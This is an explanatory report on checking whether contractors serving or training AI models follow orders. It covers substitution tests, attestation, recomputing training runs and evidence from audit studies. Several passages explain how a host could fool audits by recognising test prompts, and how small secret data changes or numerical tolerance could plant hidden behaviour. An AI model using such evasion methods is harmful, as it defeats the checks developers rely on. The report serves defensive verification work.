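| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

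The power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one chip. The test did worst with Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the model ordered. When the long answers came from that model's developer, the power was 0.00, and it reached only 0.07 with 400 requests and 25% substitution.

Repeating an audit helps when the power is low but not zero. At a power of 0.33, five independent audits would catch the host at least once about 86% of the time. They would also flag the honest host most prone to false positives in that setting about 16% of the time, so a single flag is a reason to investigate. At a power of 0.00, neither repeated audits nor a large contractual penalty would help.

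API-TAIL also counts serving a model with 8-bit or some 4-bit weights as honest, so it isn't designed to catch the kind of compression that weakened refusals in Kadadekar's tests. It can also wrongly flag other changes as substitution. One host openly added its own instructions to every request, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. That host may have been serving the right model, although hidden instructions can affect safety too.

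Mei and colleagues, who work for the company TokenRhythm Technologies, compared API-TAIL with their own adaptations of the older tests. When they set those tests to tolerate the same honest configurations, both the rank-based test and maximum mean discrepancy had a power of 0.00 against 10% substitution on short answers. The comparison may be unfair to the older tests, which were designed for known settings, but hosts seldom publish their settings.

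#### When the host returns probabilities

Some hosts also return the probability that the model gave to each token. Cai and colleagues consider these probabilities the strongest evidence that software can provide, because even a small change to the weights alters them. Different chips and software also alter them slightly, so the auditor has to tolerate small differences. Four of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025 returned no probabilities, and a host can avoid the test by no longer returning them.

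### Audits that the host can recognise

All these tests work only if the auditor gets the same service as everyone else. A dishonest host could compare incoming requests with known test questions and send any matches to the model that was ordered. If 200 of a customer's 100,000 requests are recognisable tests, the host can use the ordered model for those and still keep 99.8% of its savings.

A host can easily recognise a maximum mean discrepancy test because it needs several answers to the same prompt, and Cai and colleagues used random strings from Wikipedia as prompts. Moonshot's prompt set is fixed and public, so it can help hosts find their own faults, but a good result is weak evidence that a host isn't cheating. Zhang and colleagues report that some services now display "model verification passed" badges, and describe such claims as unverifiable.

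Zhu et al. and Mei et al. both use ordinary-looking prompts and send one request for each. The auditor needs an ordinary account too, since a host could give good service to anyone it knows to be an auditor. A developer that rents an open model can also save the answers it receives in its normal work and score a random sample of them later, so the host has no test to recognise. The developer would have to set the threshold on similar prompts, and repeat the check periodically because a host can switch models at any time.

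### Attestation

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which software and model it is running. The host loads both into a protected part of the chip that the host's staff cannot alter. The chip calculates a digital fingerprint of them and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the model it ordered. Unlike the statistical tests, this can reveal any change to the weights, including quantisation, and the host gains nothing by recognising the check.

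Cai and colleagues measured what this costs for a model with 8 billion weights on one Nvidia H100 chip.

| | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms |
| Delay before the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 |

Hosts normally serve many customers at once, so the loss of about 3% in the last row matters most to them. If a million tokens cost a host $2, this loss would add about 6 cents. The loss could be greater for a large model spread over many chips.

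The host has to agree to this and have suitable chips, and the customer has to trust the chips' manufacturer instead of the host. The customer also needs to know which fingerprint to expect, which is difficult unless the host runs published software. The statement covers only one machine, so a host could show the customer an attested machine and send the requests to another. An encrypted connection that ends inside the protected part of the attested machine prevents this.

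The fingerprint must cover the settings as well as the weights. Otherwise a host could pass the check while running the right model with a compressed working memory. Even a complete fingerprint proves only that the host ran a particular set-up, not that the set-up works correctly. The engineer's first copy of Kimi K2 could have passed with all three faults if the customer had approved that version of the software.

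## Whether an outsourced training run was done as ordered

Developers can also pay another firm to do the training. The developer supplies a model, the data and the settings, such as the number of steps, and the contractor runs the job on its own chips. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and its weights change slightly. The data may include thousands of examples that teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. If the developer receives only the finished weights, it has no record of how the contractor produced them.

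### What a contractor could skip

| Shortcut | What a test of the finished model might show |
|---|---|
| Fewer steps | Lower scores after a large cut, probably nothing after a cut of 2% |
| Omitted data | Missing refusals if most of the safety examples are gone, little if only a few of each kind are |
| Lower precision during training | Slightly worse predictions |
| An older model, reused or trained a little further | Possibly nothing, if the older model is good |

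Even when a shortcut does lower the scores, the developer may not realise it, because it doesn't know what scores the full training would have produced. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the same 1.6-billion-weight design on the same data, one with mostly 8-bit arithmetic and one with 16-bit. By the end, the 8-bit version was worse by the equivalent of giving the correct next token about 18% less probability. They could measure this gap because they had trained both versions, but a developer that ordered 16-bit training and received the 8-bit model would have only that one.

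### Recomputing part of the run

The developer can require a log that is detailed enough for it to repeat parts of the run. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced this approach, both to settle disputes over who trained a model and to check the work of hired trainers. It has four steps:

1. The trainer records the starting weights. These must be random numbers from a declared distribution or an earlier model with its own log.
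2. During the run, the trainer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. It also records the settings, which examples it used at each step, and a digital fingerprint of those examples.
3. The checker measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and selects the segments with the largest movements.
4. For each of these, the checker loads the first checkpoint, repeats the training on the same examples and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The segment passes if the difference is below a set tolerance.

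Trainers usually save checkpoints anyway, so the log adds little to their costs. The checker needs suitable chips and access to the data and weights, which a developer that ordered the training should have.

Checking the segments with the largest movements helps catch a forger whose log contains a few big jumps, but it is a poor way to find skipped work. A contractor could train one segment and report it as two, each with half the movement, and neither would stand out. If segments are chosen at random, the contractor can't avoid a check by keeping the reported movements small.

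Suppose a contractor logs a run in 1,000 segments but skips 20 of them and makes up the checkpoints. The developer recomputes 50 segments at random. Its chance of including at least one of the skipped segments is

1 − (980/1000 × 979/999 × … × 931/951) ≈ 65%

This takes about 5% of the run's computing, plus the time to load the checkpoints. A 95% chance would require 138 segments, or about 14% of the run.

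A 65% chance of detection is a strong deterrent because one faulty segment is enough to reject the whole run. If the computing costs $1 million, skipping 20 segments saves the contractor $20,000, so the shortcut loses money on average if getting caught costs more than about $31,000. Losing payment for the run would cost the contractor far more than that. But the check costs the developer $50,000, which is worthwhile only if the skipped training matters much more than its share of the computing bill.

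Safety training may well be too important to check only by random sampling. If all the safety examples are in one segment, a random sample of 50 segments has only a 5% chance of including it, so the developer should recompute that segment every time.

### Sealing the log and choosing what to check

As with tests of a hosted model, the contractor must not know in advance which other segments the developer will check. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) built a system in which the contractor hands over fingerprints of all its records before the segments are chosen at random. If the contractor changed a record afterwards, it would no longer match its fingerprint.

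They tested the system on a 100-step fine-tuning run of a model with 7 billion weights, in which they had planted a skipped update and two false log entries. The checker drew ten steps at random. It accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the log listed the size of the weight change as zero but recomputation gave 0.085. Separate checks aimed at the other two faults caught both.

The random check took about 145 seconds, and the training took 363. To check one step, the system had to start from the last checkpoint before it and repeat every step in between, so it recomputed 34 steps before it stopped. The 5% in the earlier example assumes that every segment starts at a checkpoint and the developer checks whole segments.

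Xia and colleagues also tried to save work by checking unusual-looking steps more often. When the faulty steps used the wrong learning rate, the setting that controls how much the weights change, an audit with about a 90% chance of selecting one took 49% less time in one test and 67% less in another. When the fault was a skipped update, the audit took 38% longer because those steps didn't look unusual. The trainer in these tests still calculated the skipped updates and only failed to apply them, so skipping saved no computing. Real cost-cutting might look different, but until someone tests that, a plain random sample seems safer.

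### Why honest recomputations differ

Computers round almost every result to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. In a common 16-bit format, (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 gives 1, but 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) gives 0, because the format cannot represent −65,503 and rounds it to −65,504. Chips split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a short multiplication whose exact answer is 0.002. Nvidia's A100 chip returns 0.0020, while its L40S returns 0.

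These small differences build up. Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. After one step, the two models were about 0.1% as far apart as two models trained independently. By the end, they were about 96% as far apart. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that two honest runs on different chips can be equally accurate overall and still give very different answers to individual questions.

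The developer therefore has to compare short segments and tolerate small differences. The tolerance has to be loose enough for honest contractors to pass, but the check then misses any deviation that changes the weights by less than the tolerance. A contractor might leave a few safety examples out of every segment and still pass each one, and recomputing more segments wouldn't help. Badash and colleagues warn that a malicious provider could hide harmful changes within such small differences.

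### Forged logs and checks on the data

Researchers soon showed that forged logs could pass the original proof-of-learning scheme. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how a forger can choose "random" starting weights that are already close to the finished model, or invent or reorder examples so that training moves the weights in the desired direction. In outsourced training, the developer supplies the data, so the contractor can't easily invent examples, but it could still try the other methods to pass off an older model as the result of a new run.

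Choi and colleagues guard against forgery by calculating the starting weights and the order of the examples from a fingerprint of the data. Changing a single character in one example would completely change the order, so a forger cannot adjust the data or the order to suit a model it already has. When training starts from an existing model, the developer can instead check that the first checkpoint matches the model it supplied.

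They also developed a cheap test for omitted data. Immediately after training on an example, a model predicts it better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage then fades. The checker measures how much the advantage grew during a segment, both for examples the contractor claims to have used and for examples that everyone agrees were kept out of training. It then picks a low level of growth and calculates

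maximum share omitted ≈ share of claimed examples below that level / share of held-out examples below it

Suppose 10% of the held-out examples fall below the level, but only 1% of the examples the model trained on do. If the contractor used all the claimed examples, dividing their rate by the held-out rate gives 10%, which indicates that it omitted at most about 10% of them. If it secretly left out half, those examples behave like held-out ones, so about 5.5% of the claimed examples fall below the level and the ratio rises to 55%.

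Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, using 1% of the training data. The test consistently distinguished honest segments from those with omissions, even when the omissions were small. They estimate that their new checks take 1.3% as much computation as the original training, which makes it practical for a developer to check every segment. The developer can use high results to choose which segments to recompute, though a high result doesn't prove that data is missing.

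The method has large gaps. It can miss small amounts of secretly added data, which may be enough to plant a hidden behaviour, and the effect it measures seems to weaken near the end of training. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, including training on human preferences, because that training uses the model's own attempts, which nobody can specify in advance.

### Getting exactly the same result

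A developer would need no tolerance if honest recomputations matched exactly. The simplest way to make them match is to use the same type of chip and the same software, set to do everything in a fixed order. Xia and colleagues did this and exactly reproduced all 2,100 steps they tested on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. This method and the record-keeping together made training 13% to 50% slower for a 7-billion-weight model, depending on the length of the text.

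Matching results across different chips is harder. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* proposes calculating at higher precision, rounding the results and logging close rounding decisions so that the checker can copy them. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, this log takes up 18 megabytes per step. The start-up Gensyn instead wrote RepOps, a software library that performs additions in the same order on every chip.

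Donaghy and colleagues used RepOps to train OPEN-1B on 48 Nvidia chips for about a month. They published the data, the code and regular checkpoints, and anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit. Repeating the whole run on one machine is not feasible, so they want many volunteers to check different steps. Training cost about five times as much as it would have with standard optimised software. Partly because of this expense, they used about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and OPEN-1B does worse on benchmarks.

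Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of Nvidia chips round and add numbers, then wrote a program that exactly reproduces the chips' matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. The contractor can train as usual, with no slowdown, and only has to disclose which chip it used. Matrix multiplication is most but not all of the work in training, so the program cannot yet recompute a whole run.

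### Two trainers and a referee

With exact results, a developer can pay two contractors to do the same job and compare fingerprints of the finished weights. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe how a referee, who may be the developer, can settle a disagreement without repeating the run:

1. Both trainers send fingerprints of their checkpoints, and the referee finds the first one that differs.
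2. They rerun the stretch before that checkpoint and send fingerprints at shorter intervals. This continues until the referee has found the first step on which they disagree.
3. They send fingerprints for every operation in that step, such as a single matrix multiplication, and the referee finds the first operation that differs.
4. The referee checks that operation, recomputes it if necessary, and rejects the trainer who got it wrong.

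If the trainers send 20 fingerprints each time, they have to rerun less than 6% of the job. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Most of the extra computing comes from the second run. In Arun and colleagues' tests, RepOps also made training a Llama model with 1 billion weights 67% slower on an A100, so two such runs would take about 3.3 times as much GPU time as one ordinary run. In return, the developer would notice a single skipped step, which checking a random 5% of steps would miss 95% of the time.

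This works only if at least one trainer is honest. If each skips different steps, the referee will reject one model and accept the other, which is also faulty. If both secretly pass the job to the same subcontractor, they will deliver identical models and there will be no dispute.

A developer could reduce the cost by hiring a second trainer for a random tenth of its jobs without telling the first. If every job used RepOps, the average cost would be about 1.8 times that of ordinary training.

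### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof would let the contractor show that it followed the specification without anyone repeating the work. The contractor expresses the training calculations as equations and produces a short proof that it has numbers satisfying all of them. Forging such a proof is practically impossible, and the proof need not reveal the data or weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than answering a request, because it is long, it often involves randomness, and each step depends on the previous ones.

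*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews how much computation proofs of training currently require. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers a form of fine-tuning that uses little compute because it trains a small addition to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step takes about two to four minutes on one chip, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A job of 1,000 steps that trains in a few minutes would need 34 to 69 hours of proving. Even proving a random 5% of the steps would take about 50 times as long as the training.

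Proofs are slow partly because they use whole numbers of up to about 256 bits, while AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. Proofs also have to account for every intermediate result. Proving one fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-weight model uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and the work fits on one chip only because the system handles one layer at a time.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids the computation needed to prove each training step by proving only that the finished model reaches a certain score on inputs the auditor chooses. A developer that has the weights can run that test itself, and a good score doesn't show that the contractor did all the training.

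Proofs are more useful when the customer never receives the weights, for example when it pays another company to fine-tune that company's closed model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a method for this case that needs less computation, in which protected hardware at the provider checks the training, much as in attestation.

### Use in practice

Some of these ideas have moved beyond research papers. Gensyn has a tool called Judge on its test network, but *Introducing Judge* describes using Verde there to check evaluations of models, not outsourced training. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a network that pays participants to help with reinforcement learning and has its own verification system. Such networks deal with strangers, whereas a developer usually has a contract with a known firm and can demand its logs.

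*Verde*, *Hawkeye* and *ReplayAudit* all discuss providers that might cut training short, but none cites a real case. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that contractors are honest, because a developer that receives only the finished weights would seldom notice that training had been cut slightly short.

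## When outside audits find deviations

A developer that cannot judge a contractor from the finished product can send an auditor to inspect the work itself. There is little controlled evidence on such audits in AI, so the best guide is an experiment on factory pollution audits in India, in which researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

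In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, began requiring yearly environmental audits of highly polluting factories. Each plant chose and paid a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Even so, plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. The average price was about $480, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

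Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed such an audit. They randomly put about half of them, 233 plants, under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
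- A central fund paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The colleges could not compete for these audits.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

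Late in the second year, the colleges also took surprise measurements at some plants under the usual system. The table shows the share of pollution readings within the legal limits.

| | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 85% | 67% |
| Colleges' measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the usual system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the limits. For dust from boiler chimneys, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The clustering alone would not prove dishonesty, because plants might clean up just enough to comply, but 59% of the colleges' dust readings were over the limit and only 7% of the auditors' were.

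A developer could look for the same pattern in a contractor's quality figures. If a contract requires 95% accuracy and the contractor reports 95.2% for every batch, the developer has reason to relabel a sample.

Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from better auditors taking over. Higher pay is also a poor explanation by itself. Auditors received about $420 more per audit than under the usual system, but taking the measurements cost them about $520 more, so they could have earned more by inventing the results.

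The re-checks made inventing a report riskier. If a re-check always exposes an invented report, an auditor who skips the work saves $520 but has a 20% chance of getting caught. Doing the work is then more profitable if getting caught would cost the auditor more than $2,600, or about three audit fees. The researchers announced no penalty in the first year, but auditors may have expected to lose future work if their reports were inaccurate.

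Duflo and colleagues could not test the four changes separately, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the re-checks.

#### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, and air pollution did not clearly change. A few very dirty plants under the usual system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers thought those readings were genuine.

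The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a plant expected serious consequences.

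#### How far this applies to AI

An AI contractor that hires its own auditor and shows the report to a developer creates the same conflict of interest. The size of the improvement may not carry over to AI, because Gujarat's usual audits were so poor. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

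Re-checks also require something that can still be measured. A second auditor can recompute part of a training run, test a hosted model or contact the universities that raters claim to have attended, but cannot observe whether a reviewer read a passage months earlier.

### What makes factory auditors report more

Clothing and electronics brands buy from factories they do not own, and many hire auditors to check working conditions there. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Every factory had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare audits of the same factory. On average, an audit reported 6.5 violations of rules on matters such as child labour, wages and emergency exits.

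| Difference between audits | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| An auditor has inspected the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained auditor has taken one more course | 2% more |
| The team is all women, instead of all men | 6% more |
| The team is mixed, instead of all men | 7% more |

More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each extra year of experience added less than the one before. Having an auditor with a graduate degree made no clear difference, so training in specific skills, such as spotting a falsified payroll, seems more useful than general education.

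The effect of who pays is much smaller here than the improvement in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so factories had less chance to shop for a lenient auditor. Gujarat's new rules also changed several things at once, not just who paid. A developer that only takes over paying the auditor should therefore expect a modest gain.

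Short and colleagues had no independent measurements, so they could not tell how many violations each audit missed. An auditor who reports more violations may be more observant or just stricter about trivial faults. The researchers also did not assign payers or auditors at random, although the firm said it chose teams mainly by language and availability.

They recommend that clients ask for well-trained auditors and rotate them. Managers at auditing firms told them that few clients try to influence who is on the audit team, and that sending the same people back saves time. An AI contractor's systems may take weeks to learn, and Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments in such cases. A developer could keep one auditor who knows the systems and replace the rest of the team.

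### The missing bolts on a Boeing 737

On 5 January 2024, a panel about the size of a door came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 at 14,830 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an emergency exit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents, found in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) that the four bolts that should have secured the plug were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

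Several companies had worked on that part of the aircraft. Spirit AeroSystems, Boeing's supplier, made the plug in Malaysia and fitted it to the fuselage in Kansas, according to Manufacturing Dive. A supplier to Spirit had installed the rivets beside it. Spirit also kept a team of locally hired contractors at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, to repair faults in its work. The trouble began there in September 2023 with five damaged rivets:

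- **1 September.** Boeing asked Spirit to repair the rivets.
- **6 September.** A mechanic and an inspector working for Spirit recorded that the rivets had been replaced. Boeing's quality staff found them "just painted over".
- **11 September.** Boeing rejected Spirit's view that the rivets were acceptable as they were.
- **18 September.** Boeing staff opened the plug to give Spirit access, which meant taking out the four bolts. Nobody created the required record of the removal.
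- **19 September.** Somebody closed the plug without the bolts. A photograph from that evening shows three of the four places where bolts were missing.
- **20 September.** A Boeing inspector signed off the job after checking that the paperwork for the rivets was complete. She did not look at the aircraft, where interior panels already covered the plug.

The painted rivets look like a contractor's shortcut, since painting rivets is less work than replacing them, but Spirit said the mechanic had confused this aircraft with another he was working on that day. Whatever the reason, Boeing found the false entry the same day because its staff checked the rivets as well as the record.

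The missing bolts escaped inspection because a removal record would have triggered the inspection, and nobody had created one. An auditor sampling removal records could not have found this case either. Boeing had records of 62 other occasions since 2018 when staff opened or removed such plugs, and the paperwork for all of them was in order. To find unrecorded work, an auditor has to start from the product, or from a separate source such as the photograph, and look for the matching record. In a labelling project, an auditor could start from the delivered labels and look for each rater's activity log.

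The removal procedure had documented problems going back at least ten years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates Boeing, had accepted corrections that did not work. It had also audited Boeing's quality system in June 2023, three months before the plug was opened. In *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), the NTSB's chairwoman said the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA".

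#### Pressure to produce

Boeing made about 52 of these aircraft a month before 2018 and fewer than ten during the pandemic slowdown. It then raised output to between 30 and 38, and hired many people with no manufacturing experience to do so. One executive estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly half to 25–30% over a decade. The aircraft also kept moving down the production line while the rivets still needed repair.

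These facts make schedule pressure a plausible contributor, but the NTSB named inadequate training, guidance and oversight as the probable cause. Nobody it interviewed admitted to knowing who had opened the plug or why there was no record. The case therefore doesn't prove that anyone left out the bolts to save time or money.

Boeing deleted its security video after 30 days, so any footage of somebody closing the door plug was gone when the plug came off 108 days later. Until then, the plug had moved upward by only fractions of an inch, too little for pilots to notice in a routine preflight check. AI developers may likewise discover careless labels only after training a model, so they need contractors to keep activity records at least until then.

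### What a certificate covers

A contractor can have one outside firm examine it and show the result to all its customers, instead of admitting each customer's auditors. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm assesses a company's controls, which are rules and procedures such as restricting who can open customers' files. The controls cover matters such as security, availability and privacy. Some reports cover the design of the controls on a single date, while others test whether they worked over several months.

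ISO 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. To certify a company under it, an auditor checks whether the company has a system for assigning responsibility, assessing risks and correcting problems. A related standard, ISO 27001, covers information security.

None of these tests the delivered work. A labelling firm could protect its files perfectly and still deliver ratings that a chatbot wrote. SOC 2 has an optional part on whether systems process data completely and accurately, but a system can accurately store a rating that nobody thought about. An ISO 42001 auditor might usefully ask whether a contractor has a procedure for checking raters' work, but would not normally re-rate a batch.

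An audit report can also leave out systems a customer depends on or describe controls that have since changed. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises customers to check what a SOC 2 report covers, when the testing took place and whether the auditor had a conflict of interest. The audited company normally hires the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's usual audit system.

Certificates can fail even when they cover the right subject. Short and colleagues describe a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers. Some were trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the standard forbids.

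### The Mercor breach

In March 2026, attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that lets programs use many AI models through one interface. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reports that Mercor, a recruiting company whose customers include OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, confirmed that the attack had affected it.

The attackers used stolen login details to move through Mercor's systems, according to Strike Graph's *The Mercor Breach Exposed Silicon Valley’s Fragile AI Supply Chain*. An extortion group then claimed to have four terabytes of data, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The group had a reason to exaggerate these figures.

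The breach may also have exposed how Mercor's customers train their models. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, and that a class action covering more than 40,000 people followed.

LiteLLM had a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate, both obtained through a start-up called Delve. These covered LiteLLM's security, so Mercor's customers could not use them to judge Mercor's. The attack happened despite them, but a sound audit might not have prevented it either, because a SOC 2 report describes past controls and a malicious update can reach users within hours. Mercor's own defence would have been to check updates before installing them and to limit what any one stolen password could open.

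Nothing in these accounts suggests that Mercor skipped a promised check to save money, so the breach is not a known case of cost-driven deviation. But it shows how quickly a contractor can lose business after a visible failure. Meta stopped work without waiting for a finding of fault and gave no date for resuming, as Infinity Compliance notes.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies obtain security certificates quickly. Earlier in 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused it of deceiving hundreds of customers. Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026) describes the main allegations:

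- Delve supplied made-up evidence, such as minutes of board meetings and results of tests that never took place.
- It wrote the auditors' conclusions before any independent review.
- The audit firms, which Delve presented as American, worked mainly from India and approved its reports without checking them.
- In a leaked collection of hundreds of draft reports, 99.8% of the SOC 2 reports had identical text, down to the grammatical mistakes.

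Delve replied that it doesn't issue reports. It said its software collects information for independent, licensed auditors, who write the final reports and opinions, and that it gives customers templates, not ready-made evidence. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the accusations false and AI-generated, according to Blasting News' *Delve nella bufera* (2026). DeepDelver answered that Delve hadn't addressed several allegations, including the one about the Indian auditors.

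Identical wording is weaker evidence than it sounds, because audit reports contain a lot of standard text and auditors could have changed the drafts. But a SOC 2 report should also describe the particular company's systems and the tests of its controls. If those parts were identical across hundreds of companies, standard text would be a poor explanation.

Delve also removed customer testimonials from its website. Some people took this as an admission, but the customers may have asked for the removal. LiteLLM has since moved to Vanta, another certification company, which also shows only a loss of confidence in Delve.

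The allegations would be fairly easy to test with re-checks like those in Gujarat. A second auditor could pick 20 companies at random, ask the directors whether the board meetings took place and repeat some of the technical tests. If the evidence was sound, these checks should confirm most of it.

### Six ways a deviation comes to light

| Route | When it works |
|---|---|
| Announced audit | The contractor cannot remove or fake the evidence before the visit |
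| Surprise audit | The deviation is visible on an ordinary day, and the auditor can get in without warning |
| Re-check of the auditor | Somebody independent can measure the same thing again |
| Failure in use | The fault does noticeable harm, and the records needed to trace it still exist |
| Leak or whistleblower | An insider has evidence and is willing to take the risk |
| A rival's disclosure | The rival had a similar fault or the same supplier, and made it public |

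The case for surprise audits is uncertain. In Short and colleagues' data, surprise audits found about 0.2 more violations than announced ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Factories usually had several weeks' notice of an announced audit, but that may be too little time to fix some violations, such as a missing emergency exit. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance under both the old and new rules, but the new rules still made them report far more honestly.

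Surprise probably matters more when auditing AI contractors, which could switch from chatbots to experts on inspection days. An announced audit can avoid this problem by examining past work. On arrival, the auditor picks a week from the previous quarter and asks for all activity records from that week. This works if the contractor handed over fingerprints of the records at the time, as in *ReplayAudit*.

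Re-checking the auditor has the strongest experimental support of the six, although the Gujarat experiment tested it only in combination with other changes. It is also fairly cheap because auditors can be deterred by re-checking a small share of reports, chosen at random. If 20% are re-checked, an auditor who invents ten reports has an 89% chance of having at least one of them re-checked.

A buyer who waits for a failure to reveal deviations spends nothing until one happens, but some deviations never cause a recognisable failure. Few developers would notice a training run cut slightly short, for example, whereas a door plug falling off an aircraft is obvious.

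Leaks can reveal what audits are likely to miss, such as an instruction to deceive the auditor. They are more likely when many people know about the deviation. If a manager tells 200 raters to use a chatbot, any of them could report it, whereas nobody else knows when a rater does it alone. But anonymous accusers may be unable to prove their claims without revealing who they are, and the law does not protect every worker who speaks out.

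A rival's disclosure can prompt a developer to search for similar faults, as Anthropic did in July 2026 after a disclosure by OpenAI. But publishing a fault embarrasses the company that found it and mostly helps its competitors. A developer could get some of the same benefit by requiring its suppliers to tell all their customers about any fault that might affect them.

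## Contracts, law and who answers for a contractor's work

A contractor has to tell its customers about faults only if a contract or a law requires it. Most other protections against shortcuts also depend on the contract. Its terms can change how much the contractor saves by deviating from the specification (s), the chance that the developer detects the deviation (p) and how much the contractor then loses (L).

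### Contract terms

Developers rarely publish their contracts with suppliers, but some model terms are public. SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), from a society of technology lawyers, include clauses on record keeping, corrective action and a duty to inform. They concern high-risk AI systems, so a developer would have to adapt them for a contract with a labelling firm. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems* has a checklist for companies that depend on another firm's hosted model. The checklist includes advance notice of changes, access to logs for an agreed period, and a way to reproduce failures without relying only on the supplier's explanation. If the contract required notice of changes, a host that switched to a compressed copy of the model without telling the customer would be deviating from it, even if the order didn't specify numerical precision.

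**Audit rights and records** raise p, though an audit right has no effect if the developer never uses it. In the earlier example, using a chatbot's rating saved the contractor $24 and audits caught 3% of such ratings, so L had to exceed $800. Suppose the contractor must also keep activity records until after training, and these let the developer catch 5% of the chatbot ratings that the audits missed. The total chance of catching one is then 1 − 0.97 × 0.95, or about 8%, and L has to exceed only about $306.

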